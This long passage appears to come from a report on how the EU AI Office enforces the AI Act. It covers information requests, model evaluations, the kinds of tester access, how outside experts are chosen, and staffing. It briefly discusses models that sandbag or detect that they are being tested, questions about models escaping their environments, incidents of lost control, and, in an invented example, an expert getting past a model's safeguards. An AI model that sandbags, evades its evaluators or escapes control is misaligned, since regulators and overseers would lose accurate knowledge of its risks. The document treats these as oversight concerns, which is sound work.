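According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with a provider before it sends a request. Article 91 does not specify how long the talks last or how they end. The Office can use them to learn which documents exist before deciding what to request, and a provider can use them to explain its methods and perhaps avoid a formal request. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission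 had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the five-year limit for imposing a fine restarts whenever the Commission invites the provider to a dialogue or sends it a request about the conduct in question. If the Commission can fine Birch's provider for its late training summary at all, a request sent on 24 August 2026 about the delay would have moved the deadline from May to August 2031. Further requests could move it again, but not past May 2036, ten years after the infringement ended.

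It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for misleading it during a dialogue, but it probably cannot. Article 101's wording, "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", could cover anything a company tells the Commission, but Article 91 mentions these fines only in connection with requests. The Commission therefore has a reason to put important questions in a formal request even if the company has already answered them in a dialogue.

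### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission can ask for the documentation that the provider should already have drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. An annex to the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and the computation used to train it. For systemic-risk models, the documentation must also describe how the provider tested the model and the results.

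The Commission can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. That could include security logs, contracts with outside testers, minutes of the meeting where managers decided to release a model, or written answers to questions. Open-source developers that are exempt from writing technical documentation still have to answer such questions.

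Information requested under Article 91 must be necessary for assessing compliance, so the Commission could not use the article to collect trade secrets for a study of the AI market. In competition cases, the EU courts have held that a company must provide facts and existing documents but need not give answers that admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies to model providers.

### Answering a request

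Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm its investigation. The provider normally has to reply electronically, with a qualified electronic signature, the strictest grade of digital signature in EU law. The official date of receipt is the day the Commission acknowledges the reply, so a company that sends its files late on the last day risks missing the deadline.

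Either the people who can legally represent the company or its authorised representative must supply the information. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

The Act does not define "incorrect", "incomplete" or "misleading". Suppose the Commission asks Cedar's provider for the results of every test of whether Cedar can carry out cyberattacks. The answer would be incorrect if it gave a success rate of 10% when the testers had found 40%, and incomplete if it contained only three of five test reports. Even with accurate figures, it could be misleading if the provider did not mention that the testers had left the model's safeguards on.

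Much depends on how the Commission words the question. If it had asked Cedar's provider only for an overview of its cybersecurity testing, the provider could more easily defend leaving out two reports. Article 101 also requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. A mistake that a careful company could have made should not lead to a fine, but sending figures without checking them would probably be negligent.

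The maximum fine for a bad answer to a request is the same as for breaking the underlying duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for failing to provide information, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

### Requests on behalf of the scientific panel

The scientific panel can ask the European Commission to obtain information for it if a third of the panel's members support the request. The Commission's rules require the member in charge of the task to show that the panel cannot do it without the information and is asking for no more than it needs. This may be hard to show before any panel member has seen the documents.

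Only the panel member in charge and the colleagues assigned to the same task, normally two, can read what the provider sends. They have access for a limited time, and the member in charge must first declare what the information is for and describe how the panel will keep it confidential. If the panel later votes on a qualified alert, nearly all of its members would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence. The AI Office regularly reports to the AI Board on the panel's applications and its own decisions on them.

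The panel has also contributed less formally. According to the European Commission, after a special meeting on 9 October 2026 the panel suggested questions for the AI Office's own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies had lost control of models.

### Whether a provider can ignore a "simple request"

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, the Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can fine the company for a misleading answer. To compel an answer under those rules, it has to adopt a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

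Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "failed to comply" with it. On this wording, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring even a simple request. Virkkunen seemed to take the same view before the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes her as saying that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August.

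A provider could still argue that it cannot be fined for failing to reply to an Article 91 request. Article 91 requires each request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not of fines for failing to reply. The DSA requires the same limited warning in simple requests and a fuller one in formal decisions, so the provider could infer that the legislators meant Article 91 requests to work like simple requests under the DSA. But Article 101 lists failure to comply separately from supplying bad information, which is difficult to reconcile with that reading.

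The Commission may avoid the dispute by proceeding in two steps. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company then risks a fine for not responding. The Commission could issue the second request as a formal decision, as the procedural regulation envisages for demands for access to a model. This would take longer, but a fine for ignoring a formal decision would be easier to defend in court. The Commission had not opened any fining proceedings by early December 2026, so the point was untested.

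### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other accounts focus on 1 September because the Commission confirmed the requests to the press that day. Virkkunen had already discussed them with Euractiv on 26 August and in a LinkedIn post the following weekend. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes the post.

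Reports also differ on who received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. But Euractiv describes two sets of questions, one on safety for some developers of the most advanced models and one on copyright for more than 30 companies.

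The spokesman was probably describing both sets together. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which fits a large group receiving general questions and a smaller one receiving extra questions on safety. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That sounds like a much narrower exercise, but Virkkunen may have described only the part that concerned the panel, which advises on the risks of such models. It is unclear whether the figure of more than 30 includes every company that received the safety questions.

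The Commission has not named the recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission's reason was the simple nature of the requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. OpenAI and Anthropic later received the requests about their incidents, but this does not show that they were among the recipients in August.

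#### Safety

Virkkunen's statements to Euractiv and the panel indicate what the Commission asked the most advanced developers:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
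- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it to the public.

The questions on security correspond closely to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. Those on outside evaluators are less directly related to the article, which requires state-of-the-art testing but does not expressly require a company to let outsiders do it. A developer that gives outside evaluators no access is therefore not automatically breaking the law, although the Code of Practice does commit signatories to outside evaluations in many cases. Answers about outside evaluators could still help the Commission judge whether a company's own testing is good enough.

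#### Copyright and training data

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers had published only cursory information or none at all.

The Commission can see without a formal request that a company has not published a summary of its training data, but it needs to know why. The company may reply that the model is old enough to qualify for the extra time, or that it never placed the model on the EU market. The Commission has to establish whether either claim is true before it can allege an infringement. If a company published a vague summary, the Commission can ask for details of the underlying datasets and judge whether the summary is "sufficiently detailed", as Article 53 requires.

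#### How lawyers read the requests

Mätzler writes that the request was "not as simple as the title may suggest" and contrasts it with the Office's very cooperative approach before August. Mätzler thinks the Office now expects providers to have worked out which of their models fall under the rules, written their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or found another way to meet its three chapters. Mätzler's firm sells help with these tasks, so it benefits if companies take the requests seriously, but it also dealt with the Office on behalf of providers and saw the change first-hand.

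TIC's en la Web, citing notes by the law firms Allegiance Law and Matheson, stresses that a bad answer to a request is itself an infringement. A provider that has met all its other duties could therefore still face a fine for a careless reply.

Before the powers took effect, Christoph suggested that the Office could establish a routine for supervision by sending requests to every signatory of the Code, rather than waiting for something to go wrong. The August requests partly fit this approach. They went to dozens of companies, but the Commission chose many of those companies because they had not published a summary or answered its earlier questions.

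### What documents can prove

Missing documents are good evidence of what a company has not done. If Cedar's provider cannot produce a risk assessment from before the model's release, the Commission has a strong case that the provider never made one. Documents can also contradict each other. For example, a security policy may allow only 20 employees to access the model's weights, while the access logs contain 200 names. Logs and internal emails are usually better evidence than explanations written for the Commission, because employees produced them without an investigation in mind.

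It is much harder to establish from documents how much computation a company used to train a model. Suppose a provider tells the Commission that it used 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. The Commission can check this with a standard approximation, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments of words in the training data) and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens:

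6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24

The declared figure is consistent with the size of the model and its training data. The Commission could then ask for the data centre's records. If they showed 20,000 chips running for 60 days, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^25, more than four times the declared figure. The company would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that it had used the chips for other models most of that time.

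However, all of these numbers come from the model's provider, so comparing them can expose a mistake or a lie in a single document, but not a consistent set of false records. A cloud company that rented out the chips might have its own records of their use, but Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from the provider.

A company can mislead the Commission with accurate test results. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20), so a report that gives only the 5% figure makes the model look much safer than it is. Results also depend on which tools the testers gave the model and how hard they tried to get it to succeed. The Commission can ask for the number of attempts, the instructions and the full transcripts, which would reveal most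 of these choices. But if a company left a test out of its answer, the Commission would learn of it only if another document mentioned it or an insider reported it.

The Commission has few other ways to check such claims. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the AI Act, unlike the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, does not directly empower the Commission to interview people, take statements or carry out inspections when supervising models. The Commission's inspection powers cover only AI systems such as ChatGPT, and it is uncertain how far it could use its findings in a case about the underlying model.

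Testing the model under Article 92 would be a good way to check claims about what it can do now, but less useful for finding out how much computation the company used a year earlier or what happened during an internal incident.

Christoph warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without providing useful information about safety. The risk is greatest when the Commission asks companies to describe their policies. If it asks a developer how it monitors the use of its model, the developer can send a well-written description of its monitoring team. The Commission would learn more by asking how many accounts the team blocked in a given month, why it blocked them, and how long each misuse had gone on before anyone noticed.

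The European Commission's procedural regulation also envisages companies sharing information in real time or close to it, with the Commission deciding how and for how long. A continuous feed of security alerts, for instance, would give a company less chance to select or edit its records before sending them.

The threat of a fine deters false answers only if companies think the Commission might find out. A written answer commits a company to one account, which a whistleblower, a leaked document or a later incident may contradict. If the Commission closed fining proceedings based on false or incomplete information, it can reopen them.

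## Testing a model: access, outside experts and procedure

Finding out what a model can do requires testing it, because a company's documents show only what the company has recorded. Article 92 lets the Commission run such tests, called evaluations, or appoint outside experts to run them, and lets it demand the access they need.

By 6 December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had begun an evaluation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. That statement does not cover other providers, and the Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so it could have started one without making it public.

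### When the Commission may test

Article 92, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows evaluations for two purposes. The Commission can check whether a provider meets its obligations, but only if the information it gathered through requests is "insufficient". It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert" from the scientific panel, though no alert is required.

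Compliance checks can cover any general-purpose model. A provider might object that it has already sent enough documents, and the Commission would then have to explain what information is still missing. Investigations of systemic risk cover only models classified as systemic-risk models, but the Commission can start one without asking for documents. If any other general-purpose model seemed dangerous, the Commission would first have to designate it as a systemic-risk model.

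CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked the Commission to state that access to a model is a last resort. Article 92 already comes close to this for compliance checks, but when the concern is systemic risk, only the general principle of proportionality limits how soon the Commission can demand access.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation. It does not need the Board's approval, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's opinion.

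Before requesting access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider to learn about its internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this step to be compulsory because a company's explanations might make intrusive testing unnecessary. The Commission kept it optional.

### The decision requesting access

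A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the request takes the form of a decision that also specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum requirements for latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can do in a given time). Without such requirements, a provider could formally comply while offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

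The provider must give access without undue delay and within the time limit. It must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Usage limits, automatic account bans and filters that block every question about hacking could breach this rule. The word "materially" probably allows security measures that slow testers down without stopping them, such as making them work on the provider's premises.

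AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that companies had no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to PPC Land (2026). The final regulation did not add a way to do so. A provider can ask for more time, as with an information request. It can probably also challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

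### What each kind of access reveals

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural regulation gives a longer list of examples but does not define them, so companies may dispute what some of them cover.

| Kind of access | What testers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| API | How the model responds to questions and tasks, and whether users can get round its safeguards |
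| Internal access | How versions that the public cannot use behave, such as one without safety training |
| Source code | How the software around the model works, including its filters and monitoring |
| Model weights | What the model can do after further training or the removal of its safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version of the model, and which safeguards, customers really get |
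| Inspecting and modifying the system state | What happens inside the model while it works, and how its answers change when testers intervene |

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model testers can inspect. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its output. They can discover dangerous abilities, but they cannot try every prompt, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. They learn more if they can also read the model's written-out reasoning, switch off its filters, or use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Most outside evaluations today rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

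Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, which may include log-probabilities. These show how likely the model was to choose each possible word. If a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time, testers who ask it 20 times will probably never see that answer. With log-probabilities, they could see the 2% directly, at least for a short answer. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the testers' own data as grey-box access. This fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

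White-box access lets testers read and change the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. They can also train the model further with their own methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, such techniques can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. They also carry the greatest security risk, because a tester could use them to reconstruct parts of the model.

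These levels do not match the legal categories. An API usually gives testers black-box access, but a company can build one that returns log-probabilities or activations, or that lets them fine-tune the model, while keeping the weights on its own servers.

This narrows one of the main disputes over the regulation. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to prefer APIs, and BSA wanted it to remove weights from the list. BSA argued that API access, joint testing or a secure environment under the developer's control would be enough, and cited research by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that counted 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. BSA's argument seems right for most tests, as long as "API access" does not mean the product that ordinary customers use.

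The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. AI & Partners called this an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". Companies do differ in what they let employees do, but the regulation does not limit the Commission to that access. The provision mainly makes it hard for a company to claim that a form of access is impossible when its own engineers use it every day.

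Access to hosting infrastructure is harder to enforce. BSA pointed out that providers often rely on other companies' cloud services and may have no legal right to let the Commission in. It asked for access to be limited to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and for a separate procedure for hosting companies. The final text contains neither. Thousands of other organisations may be running copies of an open-weight model, but this is less of a problem than BSA suggests, because the Commission can download the weights and run the model itself.

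### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) supported this power and was concerned that a provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them.

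Industry groups opposed this. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, and BSA objected that a company could no longer check whether testers had used their access only for the stated purpose. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) noted that inspectors normally keep an audit trail, and that without one the Commission might find it harder to prove what it did when it later takes action against the provider.

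The Commission can deal with the actuaries' objection by keeping its own records, which the regulation does not prevent. The security objection is more serious. If someone stole a model's weights during an evaluation, the provider would have no log of its own to show who was responsible. BSA proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol. A log that the provider could open only after the evaluation might also work. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logs only where necessary, so it permits such arrangements but does not require them.

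### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The kinds of access on the list hardly changed afterwards, and most of the changes concern the conditions of access and the outside experts.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
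|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | A broad list, with no express link to the purpose of the test | The same kinds of access, which must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Provider's logs | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" |
| Experts' contracts with providers | Commission considers the previous 12 months | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
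| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal right | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts who lose their independence | No procedure for removal | Commission may end the appointment |

The ban on constraints that impede testing was probably also new, since CCIA Europe, BSA and Uuk all commented in detail on the access rules without mentioning it. The draft required providers to give access in a "timely and effective manner", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

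BSA also wanted to delete source code from the list. This would have had little effect, because Article 92 itself mentions source code. BSA's proposal to let testers inspect the system state but not modify it would have had more effect, because it would have ruled out some of the most informative white-box tests. BSA feared that testers might alter a live model that customers were using, but testers could avoid this by working on a separate copy.

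Uuk asked for three additions that the Commission did not make: published summaries of the findings, evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, and an explicit provision for access to versions of a model with and without its safeguards.

### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can carry out an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts, which may depend on whether the AI Office has enough people with the right skills. Under the procedural regulation it can find experts by:

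- publishing an open call with selection criteria;
- picking names from a standing list drawn up after such a call;
- appointing members of the scientific panel directly;
- buying the service under the EU's procurement rules.

The standing list and the panel are probably the quickest routes, because neither needs a new selection procedure.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. That argument is weak because Article 92 expressly lets the Commission choose experts from the panel. CCIA Europe's concern about impartiality is reasonable, however, because a panel member could vote for a qualified alert about a model and then test that model for the Commission. The regulation requires experts to be independent of AI companies but does not address experts who have already taken a position on the model.

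#### Independence

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation and with other providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so someone who worked for OpenAI six months ago could still test one of its models if the Commission was satisfied that they were independent.

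The Commission must also take account of evaluations an expert has previously done for it, but the regulation does not specify whether these count for or against the expert. They might suggest that the expert depends on the Commission as a client. CCIA Europe had also warned that an expert who tests several competitors' models could leak one company's secrets to another.

Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the previous five years.

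Uuk nevertheless recommended that people coming directly from AI companies be allowed to work as evaluators until August 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates. After that, an expert with ties to any model provider in the previous 12 months would be ineligible. The Commission did not adopt this timetable. Its more flexible rule makes it easier to recruit experts now but does not become stricter later.

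#### Confidentiality and objections

Experts must protect the information they receive, maintain security protocols throughout their appointment and observe the same professional secrecy as EU officials. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. CCIA Europe had wanted adequate protocols to be a strict condition of appointment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes two ways to protect confidential information. A clean room is an isolated environment where testers can analyse sensitive material, and a clean team is a group who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. The regulation requires neither, but the Commission could include them in the conditions of access.

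A provider can submit reasoned observations if it believes that an expert lacks the necessary competence or independence. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. That is a demanding test, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. (The rule on ending appointments also refers to the wrong paragraph, apparently by mistake.)

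These experts differ from the outside evaluators whom companies hire to comply with the Code of Practice. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications of those evaluators, and the European Commission said the workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission may appoint.

### A worked example: Cedar and cyberattacks

Cedar, the invented model released in September 2026, shows how an evaluation could work. Its provider reports that Cedar found and exploited a vulnerability in open-source software in 6 of 60 test tasks (10%). Then a security company in Estonia publishes evidence that Cedar can write working attacks.

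The Commission requests the transcripts of the provider's tests, which show that the testers had left Cedar's safeguards on. In 30 of the 54 failures Cedar tried and did not succeed, but in the other 24 it refused to try. If it could have solved all 24, its real success rate would be 50%. The Commission can therefore conclude from the documents only that Cedar's real success rate is between 10% and 50%. No further document can narrow the range, because nobody has tested Cedar with its safeguards off.

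**Opening the evaluation.** The AI Office consults the AI Board. Cedar is in the upper tier, so the Commission can test it to investigate systemic risk. It could also test Cedar to assess compliance, since it is unclear from the documents whether the provider tested the model properly. In a structured dialogue, the Office learns that the provider's security team uses a helpful-only version of Cedar through an internal API.

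**Requesting access.** The Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the helpful-only and released versions, including their written-out reasoning, for 20 working days. The weights stay on the provider's servers. The testers plan to give each version 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task and four hours per attempt. That comes to 8,000 hours per version, or 333 days if the attempts run one after another. In the decision, the Commission therefore requires the provider to support 50 attempts at once, which reduces the time to about a week per version.

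The Code of Practice treats 20 working days as the minimum appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only a week. In that time, testers can usually find obvious problems but cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The procedural regulation sets no minimum length.

**Appointing the experts.** The Commission chooses two experts from its standing list and one from the scientific panel. The provider objects that one of them worked under contract for a competitor eight months earlier. The Commission must take that contract into account but may keep the expert. It replaces the expert because the provider would otherwise repeat the objection if the case reached court.

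**Running the tests.** The experts start with something cheap, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend. The paper's authors include AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, and it uses a similar case about software vulnerabilities. It discusses three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even this is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is only weak evidence of risk.
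- BountyBench is closer to the work of professional security researchers and covers more stages of an attack. It takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities, so its results are statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive.

Cedar succeeds at most of the simple tasks in the first stage, so the experts move on to the 200 realistic ones. If it had clearly failed the simple tasks, they could have stopped there. The helpful-only version solves 84 of the realistic tasks (42%) at least once in ten attempts. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, compared with more than twelve if the experts had used the provider's original 60 tasks.

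The released version solves 8 tasks, or 4%, because it refuses most of the others. One of the experts then finds a way to word requests that gets past the safeguards, and the model solves 76 tasks, or 38%.

**Reporting.** The experts report Cedar's underlying ability to show what an attacker could do with stolen weights. They separately report the risk that remains with its safeguards on, to show what an attacker could do with an ordinary account. The report also describes the tools, the number of attempts and the parts of a cyberattack that the tests did not cover. The regulation does not set a format for the report or require the Commission to publish it. If the report raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce that risk.

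### Unreleased models

The Commission would have a much weaker claim to test Cedar before its release. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. A provider could therefore refuse access by arguing that its unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose AI model. According to Constantin, lawyers have made a similar argument about OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal testing.

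The Commission could reply that it cannot properly supervise the duty to assess risks from a model's development if it cannot access the model before release. It could also cite its view that systemic-risk models get no exemption for purely internal use. This reply is strongest for a model that a company's staff already use in their daily work and weakest for one still in training.

The helpful-only version of Cedar is a harder case, because the provider has never offered it outside the company and might call it a research model. The Commission could answer that this version is the same model without part of its safety training, and that the regulation gives access to "all the elements" of a model necessary for the evaluation. The Commission seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a company could withhold the most informative version of any released model by labelling it research.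 Uuk's proposed wording on versions without safeguards would have removed the doubt.

For now, the Commission can count on testing a model only after it is on sale. Companies can offer earlier access, but then they decide what the testers see and for how long.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A model may perform worse in a test than in ordinary use, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Uuk notes that in 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR had too little information about the model to rule out sandbagging.

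Switching off the provider's logs protects only against interference by the provider, because it stops employees from watching the tests and adjusting the model. The model may still be able to tell from the task that it is being tested, for example because a supposed company network contains no emails or employees.

Deeper access offers some protection against sandbagging. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, or fine-tune it on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than the training should explain. They can also make the test environment more realistic and check whether the results change. These methods can reveal sandbagging but can't rule it out, so a high score is more informative than a low one. Cedar's score of 42% shows that it can do at least that well, whereas a score of 2% might reflect low ability, sandbagging or a poor test.

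### What a result must show

Neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation sets a pass mark, and what the Commission has to prove depends on why it ran the test. To establish a breach of Article 55, it must show that the provider's own evaluation fell short of the state of the art. Cedar's provider is vulnerable on this point because it counted refusals as failures and never tested the model with its safeguards off. A better result from a later test would not be enough by itself to prove a breach, since the later test's method might not have existed when the provider tested the model.

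To establish a systemic risk, the Commission must connect the score to possible large-scale harm. Knowing what attackers can already do without Cedar would help. Withdrawing Cedar would achieve little if a freely available model solved 40% of the same tasks, but the case against Cedar would be much stronger if the best alternative solved 5%.

Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether a test is informative enough: it should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences in performance, specific to the risk in question, and scientifically rigorous. They wrote mainly about tests that regulators require companies to run, but the same principle of proportionality binds the Commission when it does the testing. They acknowledge that there is not yet an established method for deciding how much information is enough, or when a more informative test justifies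 its extra burden.

The EU courts usually leave the Commission some discretion over complex technical judgments. But in a 1991 judgment that Mougan and colleagues cite, the Court of Justice ruled that when the Commission has this discretion, it must examine the evidence carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. A provider could challenge a report on that ground if the experts had left out failed attempts, or had kept no record of their tests, so that nobody could repeat them.

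## The AI Office's staff and technical capacity

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. About half of them work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, and probably only 20 to 30 could test a model themselves. For a large evaluation, the Commission would need help from outside experts or other EU bodies.

### The two enforcement units

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* makes the Office subject to the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal processes, so it has no hiring rules or pay scales of its own.

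Two of its six units deal with general-purpose models. The AI Safety unit, A.3, focuses on the management of risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Regulation and Compliance unit, A.2, also works on the rules for AI systems. The other four units, listed in data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, cover robotics, innovation policy, health and "AI for societal good".

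Lucilla Sioli has headed the Office since 2024, but the Commission took longer to fill other senior posts. The AI Safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025, after model providers' duties had begun, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The unit had by then recruited some well-qualified people, including researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute.

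### What the published headcounts include

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI Safety unit. She was replying to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The larger figure includes staff who promote the use of AI in industry. Agence Europe quotes Virkkunen as saying that most of the AI Safety unit has a technical background, "particularly in cybersecurity".

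A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the "evaluation unit" had 36 staff. No unit has that name, so this is almost certainly the AI Safety unit as well. Some people may have left since June, or one of the counts may exclude staff on loan from national governments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times put the unit at about 40 staff in late September, so it does not seem to have grown since enforcement began.

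Politis gives a total of 71 people for the two enforcement units. If the AI Safety unit has 36 to 41 of them, that leaves 30 to 35 in Regulation and Compliance.

None of these figures shows how many people can test a model. Virkkunen's "majority" implies at least 21 people with technical backgrounds in the AI Safety unit. Transformer reports that the Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in 2024. Some of them may work in other units or have left. An estimate of 20 to 30 technical staff is consistent with both figures. But a cybersecurity specialist who can judge whether an attack written by a model works may not know how to fine-tune the model or read its activations. The technical staff also have to review risk assessments, talk to providers and analyse replies to information requests.

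#### The posts announced for 2027

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the Office was expanding by 38 people "who will begin monitoring AI companies". The Commission was still looking for applicants at the time. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, with applications due by 8 September 2026. These are probably the 38 positions in McNeil's report.

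The posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. The posts include roles for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, and the Commission has not said how many of each it wants.

Many of the new staff may not work on models at all, so the expansion may do more for the duties that the AI Omnibus added than for testing models. In November 2025, the Commission planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026) describes a vacancy for an assistant in Regulation and Compliance, whose duties include helping to recruit staff for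 enforcement under Article 75, which concerns AI systems.

The Office has also grown more slowly than planned. When it launched, Euronews (2024) reported a target of 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. The Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of at least 160. In June 2026, Virkkunen still gave the total as "more than 140".

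### How the Commission recruits

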